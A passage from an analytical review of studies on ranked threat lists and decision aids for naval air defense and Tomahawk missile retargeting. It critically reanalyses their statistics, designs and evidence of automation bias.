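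The same rule can hide a threat. If all six critical cues had normal values, the program would stop before checking whether the aircraft was following the ship or visibly carrying weapons, so an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it by imitating those values.

The starting template matters at least as much. The researchers inferred that people use templates, but did not study how people choose one. An aid needs a way to choose one, and the procedure the researchers describe has no step for abandoning a template that fits badly. If the program starts by treating an airliner as a military aircraft, it compares the airliner with the wrong expectations.

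### How well did the ratings match?

The researchers ran the algorithm on data from one of their experiments and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was *r* = .708 (*p* = .022), where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. The square of .708 is about 0.5, so the algorithm accounted for roughly half of the variation in the human ratings, which is respectable for a set of hand-built rules.

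Liebhaber and Feher do not say how many data points went into the correlation, but a correlation of .708 with a *p*-value of .022 suggests about ten, assuming a standard two-tailed test. With 17 points, one for each participant, *p* would have been below .002. Most likely, the researchers compared ratings for about ten aircraft, averaging the participants' ratings for each.

With only ten data points, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.93 by the usual approximation, so the agreement could be anything from slight to excellent. The test also may not have been fully independent, because the data came from the same 2000 research report that the paper cites for the importance of the cues. An algorithm usually does better on data that helped to shape it than on new cases.

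Even a precise correlation would not show whether the algorithm and the participants put the same aircraft first. With ten aircraft and evenly spaced ratings, the algorithm could rank nine in the same order as the participants but put the one they consider most dangerous seventh. The correlation would still be about 0.75, higher than in the study. A crew that relied on this list would look at six other aircraft before the one the participants considered most dangerous.

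The correlation can also be low when both sides agree on which aircraft comes first. If the participants' ratings of ten aircraft are evenly spaced, and the algorithm rates their top aircraft high and the other nine almost equally low, the correlation is only about 0.52. For a ranked list, it would be more useful to know how often the top choices match and how far down the algorithm's list the experts' top choice falls. Liebhaber and Feher list a close match with human-made priority lists as a goal for such a system, but they report only how the ratings compare.

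They add that the algorithm performed within the range of variation among the human experts. This test is easier to pass when the experts disagree more. If participants rate an aircraft anywhere from 2 to 6, an algorithm can give it almost any middling score and stay within the range. The algorithm also rated enemy aircraft significantly higher than friendly ones. This check is necessary, but officers rarely need help ranking a known enemy above a known friend, and unidentified aircraft are harder to rank.

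### What could make an order correct?

When experts disagree, the average of their ratings can misrepresent all of them. Suppose half the officers think an unidentified aircraft is an attacker and rate it 6, while the other half think it is a lost airliner and rate it 2. The average is 4, which puts the aircraft in the middle of the list, where no officer would have put it. An algorithm that rates it 4 would match the average exactly but agree with none of the officers.

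A majority vote can't always settle disagreements among officers over how to rank threats. If three officers rank three tracks as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so there is no majority order for the machine to match.

A fairer test would compare the machine with individual officers. Researchers could give a group of officers the same tracks, ask each to rank them, and count how often any two officers rank the same track first. If two officers agree 60% of the time, a machine that matches an officer's first choice 60% of the time on average is about as good a match as another officer would be. Demanding 95% would be unreasonable, because when officers split evenly between two tracks, no machine can match more than half of them.

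Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of accuracy when the experts share a mistake. Liebhaber's participants stuck with their first judgment of an aircraft, and an algorithm that closely imitates them will tend to be wrong in the same cases. If researchers had asked the crew of the Vincennes to rate the approaching airliner, an algorithm that wrongly rated it a high threat would have agreed closely with them.

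The problem can spread to later tools. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* reports that earlier research on how people assess threats helped develop all three of its simulations. If a developer tests an aid against simulated crews whose behavior comes from the same studies as the aid's own rules, close agreement proves little. Taşdemir and Atan (2026) apply neural networks to threat assessment in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*. If developers trained such networks on the officers' ratings, the networks would also copy any compromise in those ratings.

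An experimenter can avoid relying on opinion by giving participants an explicit rule for ranking aircraft, or by scripting an attack by one of them. The rule gives a clear right answer, but only for people who accept it. The scripted attack establishes which aircraft was hostile, but not which one deserved attention first on the evidence available at the time. For example, an airliner that descends toward a warship without answering radio calls may be harmless, but the crew would still be right to look at it first.

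## Do priority displays help when the order is right?

A clean test of a ranked list would give some crews a list known to be in the right order, give others the same screen without it, and compare the results. Two US Navy experiments, both with experienced Navy personnel, came fairly close. One compared a set of new displays, including a priority list, with the crews' usual equipment. The other dimmed the less threatening aircraft on a map instead of listing the most threatening ones.

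### The TADMUS trial

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a trial with eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Every team ran four simulated scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype aid added. The researchers varied the order across teams so that practice would not favor either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many tracks, little time, and several aircraft whose intentions were unclear.

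The version they tested did have a track priority list, which was one of seven modules. The others summarized a track's data, plotted its recent movements, showed planned responses, laid out the evidence for and against a threat, compared the track with typical aircraft, and listed alerts. The aid had no map of its own, so officers still relied on the one in their existing system.

In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain how they expected officers to use the list. Crews in earlier experiments had sometimes overlooked an important contact. An officer could now glance at the list to make sure they had not missed one, and open the evidence panel if a track's high position seemed odd. On this view, officers form their own priorities first and use the list to check them, rather than starting at the top and working down.

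| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early and middle of scenario | More (*p* < .05) |
| Critical contacts identified, late in scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (*p* < .05) |
| Warnings and radar illuminations | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer (*t*(15) = 2.16, *p* < .05) |
| Clarifying messages | Fewer according to the abstract, no overall difference according to the detailed results |
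| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant (*t*(15) = 0.96) |

The result for critical contacts is the most relevant to priority lists. At set times the researchers asked each team which tracks were of greatest interest, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Early on, teams with the aid named more of the experts' tracks. By the end, teams without it did about as well, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious anyway, as Morrison and colleagues suggest. Earlier recognition still helps, since it leaves a crew more options.

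The researchers do not report comparing the aid's own top tracks with the five experts' choices, so it is unclear whether the order was right. The officers may have found the critical contacts with the help of the list, or they may have used the plots of each track's movements while the list ranked other contacts higher.

Experts scored each team's tactical actions against the rules of engagement. Teams with the aid were more likely to take defensive measures in time, but they warned and illuminated about as many aircraft as without it. Illuminating means pointing a fire-control radar at an aircraft, which its pilot may take as a prelude to attack. Some experts argued that holding back can be good judgment in crowded coastal waters. They have a point, but this makes the count hard to interpret, because an officer who warns fewer aircraft may understand the situation better or may have missed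 something.

Morrison and colleagues plot the percentages for contacts and actions in bar charts and print only the significance levels, so the direction of the gains is clear but their exact size is not. The evidence on messages is also weaker than the abstract suggests. About 20% of messages were clarifications, and the detailed results show no overall change in them, although their content changed. Questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals made up a smaller share when the aid was available, while questions about a track's location were as common as before. We would expect this pattern if the officers were reading the aid, because it displayed speed and altitude but did little to help them find a track on the map.

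The significant fall was in messages that passed on sensor data. That test had 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 pairs of observations from only eight teams. Observations from the same team are unlikely to be fully independent. With one pair per team, *t* would have to reach about 2.36 to be significant at the same level. The value of *t* would also change, so this borderline result might or might not remain significant.

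### How much was due to the list?

The trial can't show whether priority displays help when the order is right, because it tested the modules only as a package. Morrison and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test them separately.

Observers noted once a minute whether each officer was attending to the aid, and on average officers were doing so 66% of the time. They mostly used the top half of the screen, which showed the track summary, movement plot and planned responses. The priority list was in the bottom half. The list may still have mattered, because an officer needs only a second or two to read the top of it, and an observer who records once a minute will miss most such glances. One glance can also decide which aircraft the officer studies for the next five minutes.

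Morrison, Marshall and colleagues (1997), in *Eye Tracking in Tactical Decision Making Environments*, tried to get a better measure by recording the eye movements of seven officers. In the preliminary results, the officers looked at the aid about 5.5 times a minute and spent less than a third of their time on it. The researchers did not simply remove modules one by one, because the modules share data and removing one leaves a gap that the experimenter has to fill with something comparable, and because skilled officers are good at working around a poor display.

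This difficulty is smaller for a ranked list than for most modules, because an experimenter can shuffle the list to remove the ranking while keeping all the data about the tracks.

After the trial, officers asked for a way to override the aid's priorities and for a more graphic list with more tracks. The next version showed tracks as a row of small buttons along the bottom of the screen, ordered from highest priority on the left to lowest on the right. Morrison and colleagues thought the buttons' movement would draw an officer's attention away from a track he had fixated on. It might, but the buttons would also move whenever noise made two tracks of nearly equal priority swap places.

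Officers liked both versions. They rated the older one 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness. Schmorrow (1998) tested the newer one in *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*. All his participants said they enjoyed working with it, and it met his target for satisfaction, but it missed his targets for ease of use and for completing 90% of the set tasks. So how much people like such an aid is a poor guide to how well they can operate it.

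*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a planned follow-up comparing eight teams that had both the aid and special training with eight that had neither. The researchers intended to record which threats the officers put first, a very relevant measure, but a difference could have come from the training alone, so the comparison would not have isolated the effect of the list either. Five more teams used the aid without the training, mainly to refine the procedure.

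### Dimming symbols on the map

Dimming guides the user's attention on the map, without a separate list. An algorithm continuously scores each aircraft's threat and fades the symbols of the less threatening ones so the others stand out.

St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) tested dimming on 27 experienced Navy users in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (also the title of a 2005 journal article on the test by St. John, Smallman and colleagues). The users monitored a crowded simulated airspace and defended against significant threats. Their responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the dimmed map than with an ordinary one. If that means 25% less delay, a 40-second response would take 30 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 2.5 km in the ten seconds saved. The benefit was greatest for threats toward the edges of the display,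 where a busy user may be slow to look. Twenty-five of the 27 users preferred the dimmed map.

Dimming hardly changed which aircraft the users judged to be significant threats. The conference paper reports no effect, and the journal article reports "very little". The users also distrusted the algorithm to some extent and spot-checked its assessments. They seem to have used the dimming to decide where to look but judged the threats themselves, which is how designers hope people will use a priority list. The finding doesn't show that their judgments were correct, because users who overlooked the same threat on both maps would also have given matching judgments.

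An average gain of 25% could also hide a loss on any threat that the algorithm dimmed by mistake, because the display draws attention away from those aircraft. How often this happens depends on the cutoff. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an experiment that compared a medium cutoff with a high one.

Suppose a map shows 60 aircraft, one of which is a threat. The user checks one aircraft every two seconds, starting with the bright ones but otherwise in random order. A medium cutoff leaves 15 aircraft bright, and a high cutoff leaves six.

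| Display | Average time to reach the threat |
|---|---|
| No dimming | 61 s |
| Medium cutoff, threat bright | 16 s |
| High cutoff, threat bright | 7 s |
| High cutoff, threat dimmed | 67 s |

The high cutoff is nine seconds faster than the medium one when the threat stays bright and 51 seconds slower when it dims the threat. If the medium cutoff never dims a threat, the high one is faster on average only when it dims fewer than 15% of them. Even then, average time may be the wrong thing to minimize, because a crew can usually survive a nine-second delay but may not survive a 51-second one.

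The last row also assumes that the user goes on to check the dimmed aircraft. A user who does so finds the dimmed threat only six seconds later than on an ordinary map, but a user who stops after the bright aircraft never finds it. The safety of dimming therefore depends heavily on the kind of spot-checking that the 27 users did. Real users don't search at random, and experienced ones already know roughly where to look, which may be why the measured gain was so much smaller than the savings in the table.

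Dimming symbols on a map leaves each aircraft in place, so the user can see at once how close it is to the ship, an air route or a friendly fighter. But the six bright aircraft all look equally urgent, so the user still has to decide which to examine first. A ranked list helps with that decision.

A list gives that order but doesn't show where the tracks are on the map. An officer who reads "2063" at the top still has to find track 2063. In the TADMUS trial, the aid and the map were not linked, and the officers kept asking where tracks were. Morrison and colleagues proposed linking the two displays so that selecting a track on one would highlight it on the other. The findings on dimming therefore support using a threat score to guide attention, but they don't show that a numbered list would have produced the same gain.

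### Choosing from a list of responses

A related question about the TADMUS module for planned responses is whether officers choose differently when the aid shows them a shorter list. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, St. John (1998) showed 16 Navy officers printed snapshots of eight aircraft, five probably commercial and three probably hostile. The officers had up to 15 seconds to choose a response to each aircraft, and they also rated its threat from 1 to 7.

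Each officer saw the same eight aircraft with three versions of the response list:

- a generic list, with every response from routine monitoring to aggressive action
- a tailored list, with only the five mildest responses for a commercial aircraft and only the others for a hostile one
- a combined list, with every response shown but the suggested ones marked by color

St. John told the officers that the responses were only suggestions and that they could order something else or do nothing. For commercial aircraft, their choices still depended strongly on the list they saw (*F*(2, 28) = 17.2, *p* = .0001), and they tended to choose responses on it. Choices for hostile aircraft did not differ significantly, though an earlier experiment had found an effect for both kinds of aircraft. The lists influenced the eight officers who had served as commanding officers or tactical action officers just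 as much as the eight with less experience.

The officers' threat ratings did not shift in the same way. They apparently saw the aircraft as equally dangerous whichever list they were shown, but considered different actions. St. John concludes that the list works more like a memory aid than a source of bias in how officers read the situation. That is reassuring about their threat judgments but less so about their decisions, which determine what the crew does.

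The combined list led to choices much like those with the generic list. Marking the suggested responses had far less influence than removing the others. A ranked list also leaves every option visible, so it may steer officers less than a filtered list does, but St. John did not test ranked lists or score the choices as right or wrong. A short list of mild responses should keep officers from needlessly provoking a real airliner, but it omits the responses they need if the aid has mistaken an attacker for an airliner.

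### Speed and volume in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has recently tested software that proposes actions to battle managers in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces in combat. According to ExecutiveGov, the first experiment began with a baseline phase in which they ran a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the officer leading the team as saying that machine support can dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality.

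Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the second experiment, in August 2025, the software made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. According to the Department of War, two vendors' programs in the experiment each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour and matched human accuracy.

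That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds reading each one would need 50 minutes per problem. With this many options, some form of ranking or filtering is almost unavoidable, and the benefit then depends on which few options people see.

In one case, 70% of a program's recommendations were valid, and the Department of War says that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have made more than 90% valid. In a batch of 6,000 recommendations, about 1,800 would be invalid at the 70% rate and 600 at 90%. Operators might see almost none of these if the ranking is good, but a bad ranking could put an invalid recommendation at the top of the list.

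In the third experiment, the software drew up whole courses of action, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. Nellis Air Force Base reports these results:

| | Time | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best systems |

The gap is large, but the table compares the best systems with typical human performance. The fairest comparison would be between the best programs and the best teams, or between the averages of each. The same account describes the machine's recommendations as up to 90% faster than traditional methods. Taking 90% off 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, not less than one, so the figures probably come from different tasks or baselines, though the software was far faster by either figure.

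Viability is also a lower standard than a correct ranking. Ten viable plans would score 100% even if the best one were listed last.

The colonel in charge told the Air Force's own reporters that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning facts made up by the software. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Subtle errors are probably harder to catch, because a plan with one wrong fuel figure looks much like a sound plan. The figures from the second and third experiments show how often the software was right, but not whether battle managers noticed when it was wrong. An experimenter could test this by planting wrong recommendations and counting how often people accept them, as Skitka did with her students.

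### Which benefits have researchers measured?

In studies, responses were faster with a dimmed map, and planning was faster with the DASH software. Users of the TADMUS aid recognized critical contacts earlier, took more timely defensive action and sent fewer messages about sensor data. None of these results isolates the effect of putting the right item first. It is plausible that a correct order causes these gains, since both the dimmed map and the TADMUS aid directed attention by computed threat or priority, but this is still an assumption.

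This also assumes that crews use the time they save well. A battle manager who gets a plan 18 minutes sooner could use that time to check it, but could also just approve it 18 minutes sooner. The DASH figures cover the time it takes to produce options but not the time it takes to choose among them.

Fewer messages leave officers freer to think, and Morrison and colleagues reasonably count them as a gain. But they could also make errors harder to catch. If an officer reads an altitude silently from his own screen instead of saying it aloud, nobody at another console can hear it and object when he has misread it or the screen is wrong.

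## What did the Tomahawk retargeting experiment find?

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 students to choose a cruise missile, once with a computer's ranking of the candidates and once without it. Some of the rankings deliberately put a wrong choice first. The students decided faster with the ranking, but they gave more wrong answers when its top choice was wrong than when it was right. The design makes it hard to attribute those extra errors to the ranking.

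### Choosing a missile that is already in the air

The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile that can hit a target about 1,000 miles away. Nobody could change the course of earlier versions after launch, but a controller can redirect the newer Tactical Tomahawk in flight, for example to an anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. The Navy also wanted missiles that could circle over an area until such a target appeared, and it expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike.

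When a new target appears, the controller first has to find the missiles that have the right warhead and enough fuel to reach it. The controller then has to choose among them by weighing how soon each would arrive, how much longer it could loiter, and how important its current target is, since a redirected missile no longer hits that target.

Cummings and Guerlain separated finding the candidate missiles from choosing the best one. Finding candidates means applying fixed rules to up to 128 missiles, which is tedious for a person and easy for a computer. Choosing the best one is harder to automate because "best" is ambiguous. They separated the two tasks using a decision ladder, a diagram Rasmussen devised in 1976 that shows the steps of a decision and what the decision-maker knows after each one. If a computer takes over a step, the controller may never learn what they would have found out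 by doing it themselves.

This matters when the controller has information that the computer lacks. Cummings and Guerlain give the examples of an intelligence agency expecting another target to appear soon and a missile losing its communications. A controller who gets a finished recommendation may skip comparing the candidates one by one, and so miss the chance to apply such a fact.

### The matrix and the circles

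The students worked from a printed decision matrix, with a row for each missile and a column for each target. This is a simplified version with invented data:

| Missile | New target | Bridge | Power station | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ◐ (10:00) | Current target | | (8:15) |
| B | ● (6:00) | (7:05) | Current target | |
| C | ○ (9:00) | | (3:10) | Current target |
| D | | Current target | | |

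The numbers in parentheses are the minutes and seconds left to redirect a missile to that target. An empty cell means the missile can't be redirected to that target, so D is not a candidate for the new target. The circles show the computer's rating of each candidate, from black for the best fit to white for a poor one. The algorithm based these ratings on the time to impact, the priorities already given to the missile and the target, and the missile's ability to loiter and remaining loiter time.

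The other version of the matrix was the same but had no circles. Both versions therefore filtered out missiles that were not feasible options, but only the one with circles ranked the rest.

Suppose the briefing adds that a second launcher will probably appear soon in an area that only missile B can reach. The controller should then keep B in reserve and send A to the first target, but B still has the black circle because the algorithm does not account for the second launcher. In the earlier weapon-assignment example, too, the best weapon for one threat was the only good one for another.

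Unlike an ordinary ranked list, the circles also don't change the order of the rows. The recommended missile can be anywhere in the column, so a preference for it would come from the black circle rather than its position.

### What the students did

The participants were undergraduates at the University of Virginia taking a class on human-machine interfaces. They had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions, then a quiz on reading the matrix. Six of the 70 scored too low to continue.

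Each of the remaining 64 students took part in two trials about five minutes apart. In each trial, the experimenters described a situation aloud and projected a map of missiles and targets at the front of the classroom. The student circled a missile on the paper matrix while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. Every student had the computer's circles in only one trial, and the experimenters varied whether that trial came first or second. For half the students, the trial with the circles included intelligence that made the computer's top choice wrong.

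| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Decision time with and without the ranking | Faster with it (*F*(1, 62) = 37.1, *p* < .001, partial *η*² = .374) |
| Decision time with a right and a wrong recommendation | No significant difference |
| Accuracy with and without the ranking | No significant difference (*p* = .222) |
| Accuracy with a right and a wrong recommendation | Lower with a wrong one (*p* = .024) |

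The gain in speed is the clearest result. Cummings and Guerlain don't report average times, but the *F* value implies that the mean saving was about three quarters of a standard deviation of the students' individual savings. If those savings were normally distributed, nearly 80% of the students were faster with the circles. But the paper refers to "the decision aid test scenario", so the same scenario may always have come with the circles. If so, some of the gain could be due to an easier scenario.

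It is also unclear how much the saved time would help. In the paper's sample matrix, the controller has six to ten minutes left to redirect each candidate missile to the new target. With that much time, saving 20 seconds would rarely matter unless several targets appeared at once.

Students given a wrong recommendation decided about as quickly as those given a right one. A student who noticed that the intelligence contradicted the black circle would probably have needed time to resolve the conflict, so the similar times may mean that many students never noticed it. But with only 32 students in each group, the test could easily have missed a small delay.

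### What the overall accuracy hides

The comparison that gave a *p* value of .222 combines students who got good advice with students who got bad advice. The two effects could cancel out, so the result does not show that the ranking was harmless.

Suppose 24 of the 32 students in each group choose correctly without the circles, and that with the circles the number rises to 28 in the group given correct recommendations and falls to 20 in the other group. The total would be 48 out of 64 with or without the circles, so the overall comparison would show no effect, even though the circles changed accuracy by 12.5 percentage points in each group.

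A recommendation that is wrong half the time would also be a very poor one. If the machine were right in 90% of cases, the same invented figures would give an overall accuracy of 85% with the ranking and 75% without it. The ranking would then help on average, despite misleading people when it was wrong. The experiment can't show whether a real ranking would help, because that depends on how reliable it is and how much worse some mistakes are than others. Sending a missile to a slightly less suitable target is a smaller mistake than using up the only missile that could have stopped the next launcher.

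### Did the ranking cause the wrong answers?

Cummings and Guerlain say their results suggest that the aid induces a bias, but they concede that the test does not establish cause and effect.

The researchers tested accuracy with the McNemar test, which compares pairs of yes-or-no results. A comparison of trials with and without the circles would use only the students who were right in one trial and wrong in the other. If there were 14 such students, a 7–7 split would suggest no effect, while a 12–2 split would give *p* = .013. The test suits this comparison because every student did both trials.

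Right and wrong recommendations, however, went to different students. The *F* test confirms this, since its 62 degrees of freedom match 64 students in two separate groups. The students were not naturally paired across groups, so a test for independent groups, such as Fisher's exact test, would have been appropriate. With 32 students in each group, a fall from 28 right answers to 20 would be significant on that test (*p* = .04), but a fall from 28 to 21 would not (*p* = .07). The paper's text makes clear that wrong answers were more common after a wrong recommendation, but its bar chart doesn't give the exact counts, so it is unclear whether the difference would be significant on a test for independent groups.

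The paper's reason for using the McNemar test is that both the independent and the dependent variable have two values. If the test paired each student's condition with that student's answer, the result would provide very little information about accuracy. The test would compare the number of students who answered wrongly after a right recommendation with the number who answered correctly after a wrong one. If 24 of 32 students in each group were correct, those numbers would be 8 and 24, and the test would give *p* = .007 even though accuracy was identical. The paper doesn't give enough detail to show whether the test was run this way.

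Reanalyzing the answers could fix the choice of test, but not a flaw in the design. The students with wrong recommendations also had to remember intelligence from a spoken briefing, work out how it affected the candidates, and change their choice accordingly. This is harder than choosing a missile without added intelligence, and some students would probably have chosen wrongly even without the misleading circles.

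| | Ranking shown | No ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting intelligence | Top choice is right | Baseline for the ordinary task |
| Conflicting intelligence | Top choice is wrong | Baseline for the harder task |

The effect of a wrong ranking is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row. Cummings and Guerlain instead compare the two cells on the left, which differ in both the quality of the advice and the difficulty of the task. They don't say whether any students faced conflicting intelligence without the ranking. If the same 32 students did so in their other trial, the right analysis would compare each student's two answers with a McNemar test.

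It would also help to know which missile each student chose, but the paper reports only whether answers were right or wrong. A student who picked the missile with the black circle may have followed the machine, but one who picked the other wrong candidate clearly didn't. Automation bias is still a plausible explanation, especially since Skitka's students showed it, but here the harder task could explain some or all of the errors.

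### How far do the results carry over to a warship?

Students were a reasonable choice because there were no Tactical Tomahawk controllers to recruit. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* describes how hard it is to design for a job that doesn't exist yet, since the usual methods start by studying the people who do it. A trained controller might be more likely than a student to remember a piece of intelligence, but might also come to rely on the circles after seeing them work many times. The students may well have learned about the pitfalls of automation in a class they were taking, which could have made them more careful than most people.

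Using a paper prototype affects the speed results more than the accuracy results. Cummings and Guerlain cite research in which paper and computer prototypes gave similar usability results. But the times on a printed matrix don't count down, and participants in a classroom exercise have no other missiles to watch. A busy controller would have more reason than they did to accept the black circle without checking it.

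Each student also made only one decision with the ranking, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to distrust a ranking after it misleads them, or how often they would follow a wrong one over a whole strike. The wrong recommendation also had only one kind of cause. A faulty fuel reading could make the ranking wrong without anything in the briefing to contradict it, and a controller might handle that differently from a piece of missing intelligence.

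### Why the next prototype had no ranking

For the next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain kept the filter but removed the circles. The computer would find the missiles that could reach the new target and fill in the time left for each, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. They planned to reconsider recommendations after seeing how people made decisions with the more realistic system.

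They justify this partly by the experiment and partly by caution, because the system was new, nobody had experience with it, and it controlled weapons. Caution is the stronger reason. The evidence was weak for both bias and benefit, since the ranking had made people faster without a demonstrated gain in accuracy. A designer who cares much more about avoiding a wrong strike than about saving a few seconds could sensibly leave the ranking out until someone has tested it properly.

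The filter can also be wrong. If the computer has an outdated fuel figure for missile D, it leaves the cell empty, and the controller has no obvious reason to question the empty cell. Under the ranked design, a bad score would still leave the missile visible with a white circle. Filtering is safer only because its rules are simpler. They depend on facts, such as whether a missile has enough fuel, and not on a judgment about the value of keeping it for later.

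The experiment is better understood as a test of adding a ranking to a filter than as a test of automation against none, because the computer had already removed the impossible missiles in both versions. The paper's automation levels can obscure how small this change was. It describes the experiment as a comparison of levels 1 and 2 on the ten-level scale, where level 1 means no help at all. Elsewhere, it gives level 4 to a computer that recommends the best three missiles, which is close to what the circles did.

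### Later retargeting studies

The later studies used more realistic software but changed other parts of the task. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004), 42 Navy personnel tested a simulator with two screens. One screen showed a map and a timeline for each missile. The other showed the decision matrix and a chat box where operators received orders, status reports and questions.

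Some operators kept answering routine questions in the chat box when they should have been redirecting missiles, even though their training had stressed that chat was the lowest priority. Cummings counted operators as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after an alert that a missile needed a new target. Chatty operators had lower overall scores for decision speed and accuracy (*r* = −.292, *p* = .008).

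The relationship is modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation in scores, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. Judging by the *p* value, the analysis probably used about 80 observations, because a correlation of this size among 42 people would give *p* = .06. Each person probably contributed two sessions, which are unlikely to be fully independent.

The finding complicates the case for leaving the final choice to the controller, which rests on the controller knowing things the algorithm doesn't. Much of this knowledge would probably arrive as messages. Controllers who ignore the chat box may miss a report showing that the obvious missile is the wrong choice, but reading every message may make them decide too late.

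The same research program examined how many missiles one person could handle. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived every two minutes or every four. At 12 missiles per controller, a strike of 128 would need 11 controllers. If each controller chose only among their own missiles, a new target would seldom have more than a few candidates, and the controller could manage to compare them without a ranking. A controller who could choose from the whole strike might face dozens of candidates, which would be much harder to compare without a ranking.

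Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 University of Virginia students with the same numbers of missiles and could not confirm the earlier estimates, so 16 is not a firmly established limit. They also compared interfaces with and without the decision matrix and found the matrix useful. This supports giving controllers an organized view of their options, but it doesn't show whether adding the circles would have made the matrix better or worse.

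### Matching missiles to missions before launch

Other experiments studied strike planning, in which the planner assigns many missiles to many missions, rather than the redirection of missiles in flight. In 2005, Cummings and Bruni showed military personnel a detailed table with simple filtering and a graphical display whose search algorithm narrowed down the possible solutions. According to Cummings and colleagues' summary of the preliminary results, users thought the table was too much work but felt the graphical display left out details they needed to understand the problem. The complaint about the graphical display resembles the worry about the circles, since in both cases the computer does part of the comparison where the user can't see it.

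Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied whether planners rely more on a computer when they are short of time in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They analyzed data from 16 participants, mostly MIT students, who matched missiles to missions by hand or asked the computer for a complete plan. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements for warheads and navigation equipment, but it was usually not the best possible plan, and the participants knew this.

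Each participant planned two strikes, with five minutes for each. In one strike, new orders reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to revise the plan. The odds of making more use of the computer were about twice as high in this strike (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but overall performance did not differ significantly between the two strikes.

Boussemart and colleagues attribute the extra use to time pressure. But the new orders also made the existing plan obsolete, which gave participants another reason to ask for a new one. A cleaner test would give two groups the same change of orders, then allow one group 90 seconds to revise the plan and the other several minutes.

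Some participants said they refused to use an algorithm they didn't know, particularly one they had heard was imperfect. A few said later that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it. An experienced Air Force officer accepted its plans as good enough. The participant with the best score under the changed orders asked the computer for a plan and then improved it by swapping the assignments of two missiles. One case proves little, but it suggests that people can use a recommendation as a starting point and improve it. The paper matrix did not allow this, because the students could only accept or reject a missile.

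The experiment doesn't show how participants would have reacted to a wrong recommendation presented with confidence, because the computer never broke a fixed requirement and participants knew its plans were imperfect. In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three ways of sharing a mission-planning task between person and computer, from mostly human to mostly automated. None was clearly best across their measures. Cummings and Bruni recommend choosing among such designs by weighing drawbacks and benefits such as workload and mission performance.

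Meanwhile, the Navy was redesigning its own Tomahawk control software. Kellmeyer and Osga (2004), in *From Legacy C2 Systems Toward Mission-Centered Design*, write that users of such systems often want several solutions, ranging from the best to poor ones, so that they can work with the computer's output instead of simply accepting it. The circles offered something similar. Cummings and Guerlain's students couldn't have raised this argument for ranking because they had no experience of the job.

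Twenty-one trained Tomahawk operators from the US and British navies tested the redesign against an older version. The redesign was organized around the steps of a strike, and the older version around software functions. With the redesign, operators chose missiles about a minute faster and completed nearly twice as many secondary tasks, which were reading a digital time from a card and working out the angle between the hands of a clock. These gains came from making the software easier to navigate. The experiment did not vary whether operators saw a ranking, and although they were the people best placed to judge one, they never had to decide whether to overrule it.

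## How often do operators follow a wrong recommendation?

Other researchers have given people machine advice that was sometimes wrong and counted the mistakes. In the experiments with usable counts, people made errors after wrong advice in about three in ten to nearly two in three decisions. All of those counts come from single recommendations, so they may not apply to ranked lists, where other options remain in view.

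Some people who choose wrongly after wrong advice would probably have chosen wrongly without it, as with the Tomahawk students. The most useful experiments therefore include a condition with no aid.

### Ranked lists in a targeting task

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, tested 18 people on a "sensor-to-shooter" task, named after the steps from detecting a target to firing at it. Participants saw enemy and friendly units on a map and chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One aid supplied information about the options without ranking them. Three others gave increasing decision support, from a ranked list of options to a single best choice. The aids were right 60% or 80% of the time.

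People were faster with correct advice than without an aid. When the 80% reliable aids were wrong, all three forms of decision support reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. At 60% reliability, errors by either kind of aid reduced accuracy. People also did worse with an ordered list, so wrong decision support did harm even when the display showed the alternatives.

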